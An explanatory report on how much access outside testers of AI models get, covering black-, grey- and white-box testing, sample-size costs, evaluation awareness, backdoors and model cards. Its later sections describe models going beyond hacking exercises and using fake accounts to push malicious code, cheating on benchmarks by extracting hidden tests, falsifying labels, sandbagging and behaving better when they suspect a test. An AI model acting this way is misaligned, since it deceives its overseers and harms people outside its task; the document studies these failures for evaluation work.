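# Access for Testers of AI Systems: Black-Box Testing, the Cost of Full Access, Model Cards and Confidential Documents

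## What an outside tester can be given

In an outside test of an AI system, people from outside the organisation that built the system examine it. A bank might order one for the software that sorts its loan applications. Developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, bring in outside testers before a release to look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or planning work with pathogens. People in the field call such a test an evaluation, an assessment or an audit, without a firm distinction between the terms.

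The value of an outside test depends heavily on what the developer lets the tester see. Some testers type questions and read answers, as any customer could, while others work in the developer's offices on models the public has never used. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, concluded that properly interpreting an audit's results requires knowing what access the auditors had.

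### Two things called a black box

Engineers call a neural network a black box because nobody, including its makers, can fully explain why it turns a given input into a given output. Auditors use the same phrase for any system whose owner doesn't let the tester see inside. A system can be a black box in one sense but not the other. For example, a bank might score applicants by adding points for income and subtracting points for missed payments. Anyone with the list of points could easily follow the calculation, but the system is a black box in the auditors' sense to an applicant who sees only the refusal letter. Some companies publish neural networks in full for anyone to download, and these are black boxes only in the engineers' sense. A tester can inspect every number in one of these models and still not know what most of the numbers do.

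Opening a model to a tester removes the barrier imposed by its owner, but the scientific barrier remains. The tester can measure more, but may not understand the results.

### The parts of a model

A neural network is a very long calculation. The computer turns the input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers until it produces an output. Large models have billions of weights. Training sets their values, which then stay the same from one input to the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model, so developers guard them. The *activations* are the intermediate results the network computes as it processes each input, so they differ from input to input.

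A *gradient* measures how much a result would change if a number feeding into it changed slightly. In training, the developer expresses the model's error as a single number L and adjusts every weight w in the direction that lowers L, w → w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. A tester can do the same calculation for the input, to find which small change to a question would most push the model towards a forbidden answer. Without gradients, the tester has to guess at changes and try them out.

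Chatbots run on language models, which produce text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model computes a score z, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into *token probabilities*, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Software then draws the next token according to those probabilities, and the user sees only the token drawn. Suppose a chatbot opens its reply to a dangerous question with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" one time in a thousand. A tester who sees only the replies could ask the question 1,000 times and still have a 37 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of never seeing "Sure", but would see the risk after asking once if given the token probabilities.

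*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and testers use it to undo the refusals or to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. A developer may hold many checkpoints of what the public knows as one model, so it matters which one the tester gets. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Products often hide or summarise it, but the raw text can help a tester judge whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused or held back.

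To turn a model into a chatbot, the developer adds standing instructions (the system prompt), tools such as web search, and filters that screen inputs and outputs.

### Black, grey and white boxes, and what lies outside them

Casper and colleagues divide access to a model into black-, grey- and white-box, and call access to everything around the model "outside-the-box". Suppose a bank uses a neural network that reads an application and returns "approve" or "refuse" (the figures that follow are invented).

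With **black-box access**, the tester can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the system's internal workings. The tester of the loan model makes up two applications, identical except for the postcode, and the model approves both. But Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have a bias in its underlying reasoning.

With **grey-box access**, the tester also gets some of the internals or some controls, such as token probabilities, a few activations, or fine-tuning through an interface. The bank now shows the score behind each decision, which is 0.81 for one postcode and 0.62 for the other, with approval at 0.60. The postcode does affect the score, and a slightly weaker applicant with the second postcode would be refused a loan because of it. A black-box tester could also have found this by weakening both applications step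 by step until only one was approved, but that would have taken many more queries.

With **white-box access**, the tester can examine the weights, activations and gradients and run computations on them. A single gradient calculation shows how sensitive the score is to every numerical field on the form. If the bank has removed the postcode from the form, the tester can search the activations for signs that the network reconstructs it from the applicant's branch and employer.

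**Outside-the-box information** is knowledge about the system that is not in the model: training data, code, internal test results, safeguards, and incident records. The bank's files might show that the network learned from the decisions of loan officers who rarely lent in one district. They might also show that a separate rule sends that district's applications to a slower queue, which a tester could not discover by inspecting the weights.

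A developer can give a tester white-box access without handing over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which the tester can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. They classify it as grey-box access that is very close to white-box. In their comparison of techniques, though, it allows everything that white-box access allows except copying, so it can be treated as white-box access when judging what a test can establish. *Structured access* is the general name for arrangements that let a tester run chosen analyses on a model without being able to take it away.

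### Model, information, time

A developer does not grant a single thing called access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three grants: access to the model, information about it, and time. (They also grade the combinations, from AL1 to AL3.)

A tester with black-box access never sees the model's weights, but may still get checkpoints from during training, the raw chain of thought, the ability to switch off filters, and a model with reduced safeguards, which developers call "helpful-only". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines a helpful-only model as one that answers any request, even a harmful one. A tester with all of this learns far more than a customer does, although both have black-box access. Sources disagree on where grey-box access ends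 and white-box access begins. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the white-box techniques, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box and reserve white-box for control over the mathematical objective of the training.

Information comes in four kinds, each of which a developer can disclose thinly or thickly. Charnock and colleagues give examples of each, condensed here ("dual-use" material has both harmless and harmful applications):

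| Kind of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out; dual-use topics left in | Share of dual-use data; how much got past the filters | Full composition; methods of collecting and filtering; controlled searches of the data |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools, permissions | Non-public tool configurations; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
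| Internal tests | Bare assertions about the results | Methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of them, and of the types of incident tracked | Accuracy and thresholds of the filters | The filters themselves; the data behind the refusals |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues judge that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. Longer periods tie up the developer's staff and can delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during that time, so that the public gets a different version from the one tested.

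The usefulness of each of the three grants depends on the others. A tester with four days can make little use of a thousand pages of training records. Token probabilities can partly make up for a short visit, because the tester needs fewer samples to reach a firm estimate. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that one grant can replace another. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. A backdoor is very hard to detect with black-box access, even for a tester who has the full training data, and easier to detect with white-box access.

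For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, listed in June 2026 what OpenAI had provided for a test of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave access through a software interface to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (the name suggests fewer safeguards) and the raw chain of thought, but the list included nothing from inside the network. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its coding tool and updated answers to a METR questionnaire.

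*Full access* means white-box access, comprehensive outside-the-box information, access to staff, and enough time to use them. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted even white-box access on a closed model.

### Who tests, and who decides

Governments run some of the testing bodies. The UK and the US each set up an AI safety institute in 2023 (now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). An early member of the US institute told Lawfare, a legal publication, that its mandate covered guidelines, research and the testing of models before deployment. Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce do much of the other testing. Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, and TIME reported that Barnes thought a neutral third party should be developing these tests. Commercial contractors are also involved. Anthropic's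 *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership in which the consulting firm's specialist AI business will test models and their safeguards. Academics have mostly worked on models with publicly available weights and data. Developers also recruit individual specialists. OpenAI, for example, had a panel of experts try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help a novice.

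The developer nearly always decides what outside testers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public products and public information, and that developers who grant more do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was done under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR reported that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It also said that readers should not mistake the exercise for robust formal oversight. Transluce, which agreed to a six-week pilot at OpenAI in November 2026, may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment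 Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, which will at least let readers see what access was missing.

Law and policy have so far only slightly changed the access outside testers get. Companies that sign the EU code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term precisely. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and audits, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A smaller buyer, such as a bank that rents its loan model from a vendor, may not itself have the access its auditor wants.

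### What exists on paper

Outsiders learn much of what they know about a model from documents. A *model card* is a published statement of what a model is, what it is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. A *system card*, which developed from the model card, is a longer report that AI companies publish on a model and its safeguards. OpenAI's system cards include summaries of outside tests. *Confidential documentation* goes to a regulator, customer or reviewer who is not allowed to publish it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reasons for withholding material, namely that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

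Before a report comes out, the developer may ask for *redaction*, the removal of certain material. The developer may also offer an *attestation*, a formal statement that something is true, in place of the evidence for it. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was useful, but METR could not check it.

Documents are far easier to provide than access, and many readers get nothing else. Casper and colleagues treat the model card as a limited form of outside-the-box information, with much less detail than comprehensive records of training and testing. Brundage and colleagues doubt that publishing more would be enough, since many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. They therefore argue for auditors who can read the secret material and publish their conclusions.

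### From 2023 to late 2026

This kind of early outside testing began in 2023, when OpenAI let independent groups try checkpoints of GPT-4 before release. At the start of 2024 Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documents such as model cards. OpenAI told a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers of o3 had early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates. Several testers of GPT-5 could read the raw chain of thought. In February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the companies' own use of AI and was not tied to any release. By then some evaluators thought that tests just before release came too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing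 group Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that release to the public was no longer the barrier that mattered. In September the heads of frontier companies promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. By November Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced programmes for *embedded evaluators*, who work inside the developer's premises or systems under agreed terms, though critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's terms fell well short of the promise. On 6 December *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

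### The decision

Anyone who commissions, permits or judges an outside test has to decide how much the testers may see, and it helps to start with the claim being tested. Checking that "this chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent" requires very different access from checking that "this company would notice if its model misbehaved." The next step is to find out how well the claim can be tested from the outside, and then what inside access would add. Inside access takes money and staff time, and it creates a risk of leaks that the developer can reduce but not remove. It makes sense to weigh all this before asking which parts of the job a published model card could do and which a confidential file could do. Where neither is enough, someone has to write terms for evaluators who work inside the company. The final choice will combine these options, and readers of the results should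 be able to see and judge it.

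## Work out what testing from outside can show

Black-box testing is the easiest kind to arrange because the tester can use the same interface as a customer and the developer doesn't have to share the weights. The tester also sees the product as its users do, with the system prompt, tools and filters in place. Another team can repeat the test later, on the same model or its successor.

Testing from outside can be used to compare models. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems, used 1,810 prompt injection attacks to compare two OpenAI models. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that a model will read while it works. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 27.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent of the time against the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra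 System Card* (2026).

Outside testers have also found serious faults. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it usually did then, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues for much deeper access but accepts that black-box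 assessments have had promising results in identifying risks.

A fault that appears in a fifth of all runs is easy to catch, because 13 runs give a tester about a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Rare faults are much harder to catch because they take many more runs to show up.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one trial has no effect on the next. The chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher at 95 percent confidence, the tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

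(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million. "95 percent confidence" means that a system that fails once in 1,000 times would get through all 2,995 trials without a failure only one time in 20.

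The table shows what this would cost at assumed prices of 10 cents per question and 10 dollars per agent task, in which the model uses tools over many steps.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Questions at $0.10 | Agent tasks at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $30 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $30,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $300,000 | $30 million |

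These calculations leave out the work of checking each result and assume that no trial fails. If one trial in 3,000 fails, the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 630.

So a tester can afford to look for quite rare failures in a chatbot, but testing an agent becomes prohibitively expensive somewhere between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. A failure rate of 1 in a million can still matter, because a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day.

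### When the calculation applies

A model's failure rate depends on what people ask and in what setting, so the formula's result applies to real use only if the trials resemble real use.

The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how much a model's instructions can affect what testers see. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A tester who used only the stricter instructions and stopped after 100 runs would have had a 67 percent chance of seeing no such attacks.

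Testers can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes black-box methods unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss. Deliberate attackers add to the problem because they keep changing an attack until it works. A low failure rate on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of how well the system will resist them.

One remedy is to draw the trials from records of real use. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra produce a new one. A language model simulated the tools. To check the realism, OpenAI asked another model to pick out the real record from each pair. That model chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. An automated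 monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none of Astra's runs at the highest severity level, which by the formula rules out a rate of such flags above about 1 in 18,000.

The result is strong, but it covers only one kind of work at one company. OpenAI cautions that internal use differs from customer use. An outside tester could run the same test only if the developer shared its records, and no records exist for uses that a new model makes possible.

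### What the tester fails to draw out

Outside tests are much better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. A model that completes a task can do it, but when a model fails, the tester may have worded the task badly, supplied the wrong tools or given up too soon.

Even skilled testers can struggle to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR concluded that it could not set a limit without writing more hard tasks. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon came close to the maximum score in October 2026 on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, which left Apollo less sure of the upper limit of the model's abilities. Kinniment,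 Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Testers can partly make up for this by using several teams with different methods, and by reporting enough detail for readers to see how thorough the search was. For example, METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 states that METR used five tasks, had access for 10 business days, and did not try to judge the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its makers intended (METR, 2026).

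Testers can also ask the developer what it knows. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's own tests supplemented this information. This is a sensible way to use a short visit, but much of the conclusion then depends on what the developer chose to share.

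### What filters hide

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous microbe. A tester working from outside may not be able to tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model itself refused, or the model lacked the information to answer. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let testers study filters separately from the rest of the system. This matters because if someone gets around the filters, the danger depends on what information the model can provide.

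The developer can solve much of this by switching off the filters for the tester or providing a reduced-safeguard model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports using a reduced-safeguard version to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. That version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

But people use the model with its safeguards, so a careful tester measures it both with and without them. OpenAI did this for mistakes in office work, such as sending data to the wrong person or buying something without permission. Without any special instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8 percent of tests. With OpenAI's standard instructions on when to stop and ask the user, the figure fell to 8.0 percent. For Astra, it fell from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. Someone who saw only the figures with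 the instructions would not know how heavily Sol depended on them, and a business that built its own product on Sol might leave them out.

### Hidden triggers

Some failures are so rare that random testing has almost no chance of finding them. Suppose whoever trained a model planted a backdoor that activates only when the input contains a certain string of 16 characters, each chosen at random from a set of 64. There are 64^16 such strings, or about 8 × 10^28. A tester who tried a billion a second would need about 2.5 trillion years to try them all.

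*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no practical search from outside can find a backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train the classifier that approves or refuses its loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the amount requested. It can then sell this service to applicants.

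The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The tampered classifier checks whether small details of the application form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it gives the same answer as an untampered one. A tester would have to forge a signature to find any application on which the two differ. The proof assumes that nobody can do this in a feasible amount of time, as does much of modern security. Even a tester who had seen some of the altered applications could not make a new one.

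This works for any classifier, but only against a tester who cannot look inside. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that remain hidden from a tester who has the weights and the training data. To plant one, the company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The proofs that these backdoors stay hidden cover two simple kinds of model (random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer) and rely on further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

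So even white-box access cannot guarantee that a tester will find a backdoor. But the result concerns only models that sort inputs into classes, and a trainer who sets out to deceive. It doesn't show that backdoors arise by accident, and the white-box proofs don't cover the large networks behind chatbots.

A model might also behave badly only in certain situations without anyone having planned it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no sabotage when they asked four models to help with AI safety research. They warned that they might miss a model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught, or only when something else triggers it.

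Since detection may be impossible, Goldwasser and colleagues looked for ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The trainer could prove mathematically that it had trained the model honestly, using random numbers from a source the customer trusts. This takes much more computing than the training alone, and is harder to arrange when the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise. The customer could instead train the model a little further to try to break the backdoor, but the signature backdoors can survive that. Or the customer could add random noise to every input to disrupt the tiny changes that trigger the backdoor. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large those changes are, and a trainer who expects the noise can design the backdoor to get around it.

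### Whether customers get the model that was tested

Testers often examine a model before its maker has finished it. METR (2026) published its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that METR calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. Apollo tested a "near-final" version of GPT-6 Astra. Tests can also be run with the wrong settings by mistake, as when OpenAI found that it had set up a health benchmark wrongly and had to correct Astra's scores.

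Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know what the tests are can also cheat by changing a model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. Suppose an auditor sends a bank pairs of loan applications that differ only in the postcode. Real applications rarely come in matching pairs, so the bank's software could be programmed to detect them and give both the same answer.

Anyone with access to two interfaces can test whether they behave alike. The tester sends both the same question many times and compares how often each gives a certain answer. Suppose one version answers a borderline question half the time and another answers it 60 percent of the time. With about 385 replies from each, the tester has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At 10 cents a question, the 770 questions cost $77. Detecting a small difference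 in rare behaviour takes far more replies. To tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 with the same reliability, the tester needs about 23,500 from each interface. But any one question on which the versions clearly differ is enough to show that they don't behave alike, so it makes sense to try a wide range of questions first.

If the answers differ, the weights may still be the same, because a new system prompt or filter would also change the answers. If they match, the developer may have recognised the test and sent it to a special version. Testers can make that harder by working through ordinary customer accounts and by repeating the test after release.

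### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Some models mention the test in their chain of thought, while others may detect it without mentioning it. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same way whether or not there seems to be a test. Evaluation awareness is a problem for testers when it changes how a model behaves. A model that recognises every test but never changes its behaviour still gives accurate results.

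Apollo Research's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows how much doubt this can cause. Apollo had three days, two of them with access to the model's chain of thought, and used six environments designed to elicit deception or sabotage. In one, the model had to label data for a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, enough to rule out a rate above about 1 in 6,700.

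Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the visit was short and Astra often showed awareness that it might be in a test. Astra's chain of thought mentioned this possibility in 41 percent of samples at one setting for how long the model reasons, and in 51 percent at the highest setting. GPT-5.5's did so in 28 percent of samples at the lower of these settings. Apollo could not make the comparison with Sol because it had not had access to Sol's chain of thought.

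A rough calculation supports this conclusion. Suppose Astra never falsifies labels when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *a* of the tests. Then the rate Apollo observed is (1 − a) times the rate in real use. If *a* is one half, about what the chain of thought suggests, the rate in real use would be 0.34 percent, still far below Sol's 36 percent. So the awareness Astra wrote down cannot explain the improvement. But Astra may have recognised many more tests than it mentioned. If *a* were 99 percent, the rate in real use would be 17 percent, and Apollo could not rule that out from the outside.

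Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, Astra often considered whether its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes the targets are fake, its 60 attacks in 499 runs are weaker evidence of what it would do to real systems. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results. It also noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their instructions.

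Testers can try to measure directly how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The true effect could be larger, since Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line.

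The other approach is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model simulates the users and computer system that another model interacts with. They often found its simulations unconvincing, so they studied the requests that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sends and copied its tools and instructions. On everyday coding tasks, models could then hardly tell the simulation from records of real work. The best model chose correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the models could still pick out the tests for sabotage.

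Souly and colleagues offer a partial answer. Some tasks, such as a request to help change an AI model's values, look suspicious in themselves. If a model would be just as suspicious of such a request in real use, its suspicion during the test does not make the test misleading. This holds only if real requests of that kind look like the ones in the test.

Realistic tests may not keep up with the models. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet seen. In October, Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors but mentioned tests much more, and once greeted the evaluators who would read its chain of thought. Access to a model's internals doesn't automatically show why it behaves well. Anthropic and the UK institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree on whether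 later models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the tests.

### Models that cheat on tests

A model can also score well without doing the task. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

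In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating made the main measurement almost useless. METR wanted to measure Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it submitted work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests.

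METR scored the results in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based mainly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

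Testers can read the records of each run and close the loopholes they find. They can also leave a loophole open on purpose and count how often the model uses it. OpenAI did this with some of its hardest hacking challenges, placing a second copy of the answer where the model was not supposed to look. Sol attacked that location in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. But a model may learn to avoid traps without becoming more honest. On peralice's set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, a third of the rate for the next best model. Yet it misdescribed some of its solutions and exploited an unintended flaw in another benchmark.

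METR was somewhat reassured because Sol cheated fairly openly and OpenAI noticed and reported incidents itself. METR therefore thought OpenAI would probably catch worse behaviour too. It might be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR says the usual test before release cannot check for this, and that doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

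### Claims that outside testing can and cannot support

Outside testing can support claims like these:

- "This model can break into a well-protected computer system." A single success is enough, provided that the tester has checked it and ruled out cheating.
- "With its filters on, this chatbot refused all 300 of our questions last Tuesday."
- "On requests like last month's, this service gives dangerous advice less than once in 1,000 times." This takes about 3,000 clean trials on a fair sample of those requests.
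- "This model resists these attacks better than the previous one did."
- "These two interfaces give different answers to the same questions."

It cannot support these:

- "This model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent." A more skilled tester, or one with the filters off, might get the help.
- "This model has no hidden trigger."
- "This agent causes serious damage less than once in a million tasks." Someone would have to pay for 3 million realistic tasks, and the agent would have to treat them as real.
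- "This model behaves just as well when it sees no sign of a test."
- "Next month's customers will get the version we tested."
- "This company would notice if its model misbehaved." That depends on the company's staff, monitoring and records, which a tester cannot see by questioning the model.

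## Decide what inside access would add

Someone who wants to know what a chatbot could do without its filters needs different access from someone who suspects it behaves well only in tests. A developer can allow the methods below one at a time. They run roughly from least to most intrusive, but deeper access does not always give better answers. In some experiments, auditors did worse with tools that read or changed a model's activations.

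### Raw chain of thought

The simplest step is to let the tester read everything the model writes before it answers. This text helps the tester see whether the model refused a task or could not do it. It is also the main evidence that a model suspects it is being tested, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), published with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing.

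A tester can find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does by editing its reasoning and letting it continue from the edited text. Reading the reasoning alone doesn't show this. Apollo and OpenAI ran this test on OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model took covert actions, such as withholding information that mattered to the task. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted it.

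A tester who accepted the 13.2 percent figure would therefore have missed nearly half of the problem. The true gap may be larger, since the edit removes only the suspicion that o3 wrote down. Editing also requires more than a customer's access, because the developer has to let the tester insert text into the model's reasoning.

### Reduced-safeguard models

Testing a model with reduced safeguards shows what someone who got past the safeguards would obtain. But the developer has to make this version specially and guard it against misuse.

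A model that never refuses may still hide how capable it is, which is called *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn that training against refusals may remove only the open refusals and leave a model that quietly underperforms. In their experiments, this kind of training recovered none of the hidden performance in models built to sandbag.

### Token probabilities

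A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an exact reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(reply) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A tester who can see these numbers can calculate the probability of one particular reply without waiting for it to appear. But a harmful answer can be worded in too many ways to check each one, so in practice the tester combines the probabilities with sampling.

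Suppose again that a chatbot opens its reply to a dangerous question with "Sure" one time in 1,000. The tester writes "Sure" as the first word (called prefilling) and lets the model finish the reply 100 times. If 40 of the replies give real help, the model gives real help at a rate of at least 0.001 × 0.4, or 1 in 2,500. The rate may be higher because some helpful replies may open with another word. Ordinary sampling would take about 100,000 replies to collect 40 helpful ones that open with "Sure".

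The saving is smaller for models that reason at length before they answer. The probability of "Sure" then depends on the model's reasoning, so the tester has to sample many chains of thought as well. Developers also hesitate to share these probabilities, which can reveal a model's size.

### Fine-tuning

If a model has an ability but has learned not to show it, a little more training may bring it out. The tester can try this without seeing the weights. The tester supplies examples of the task done properly, the developer's interface runs the training, and the tester repeats the original test.

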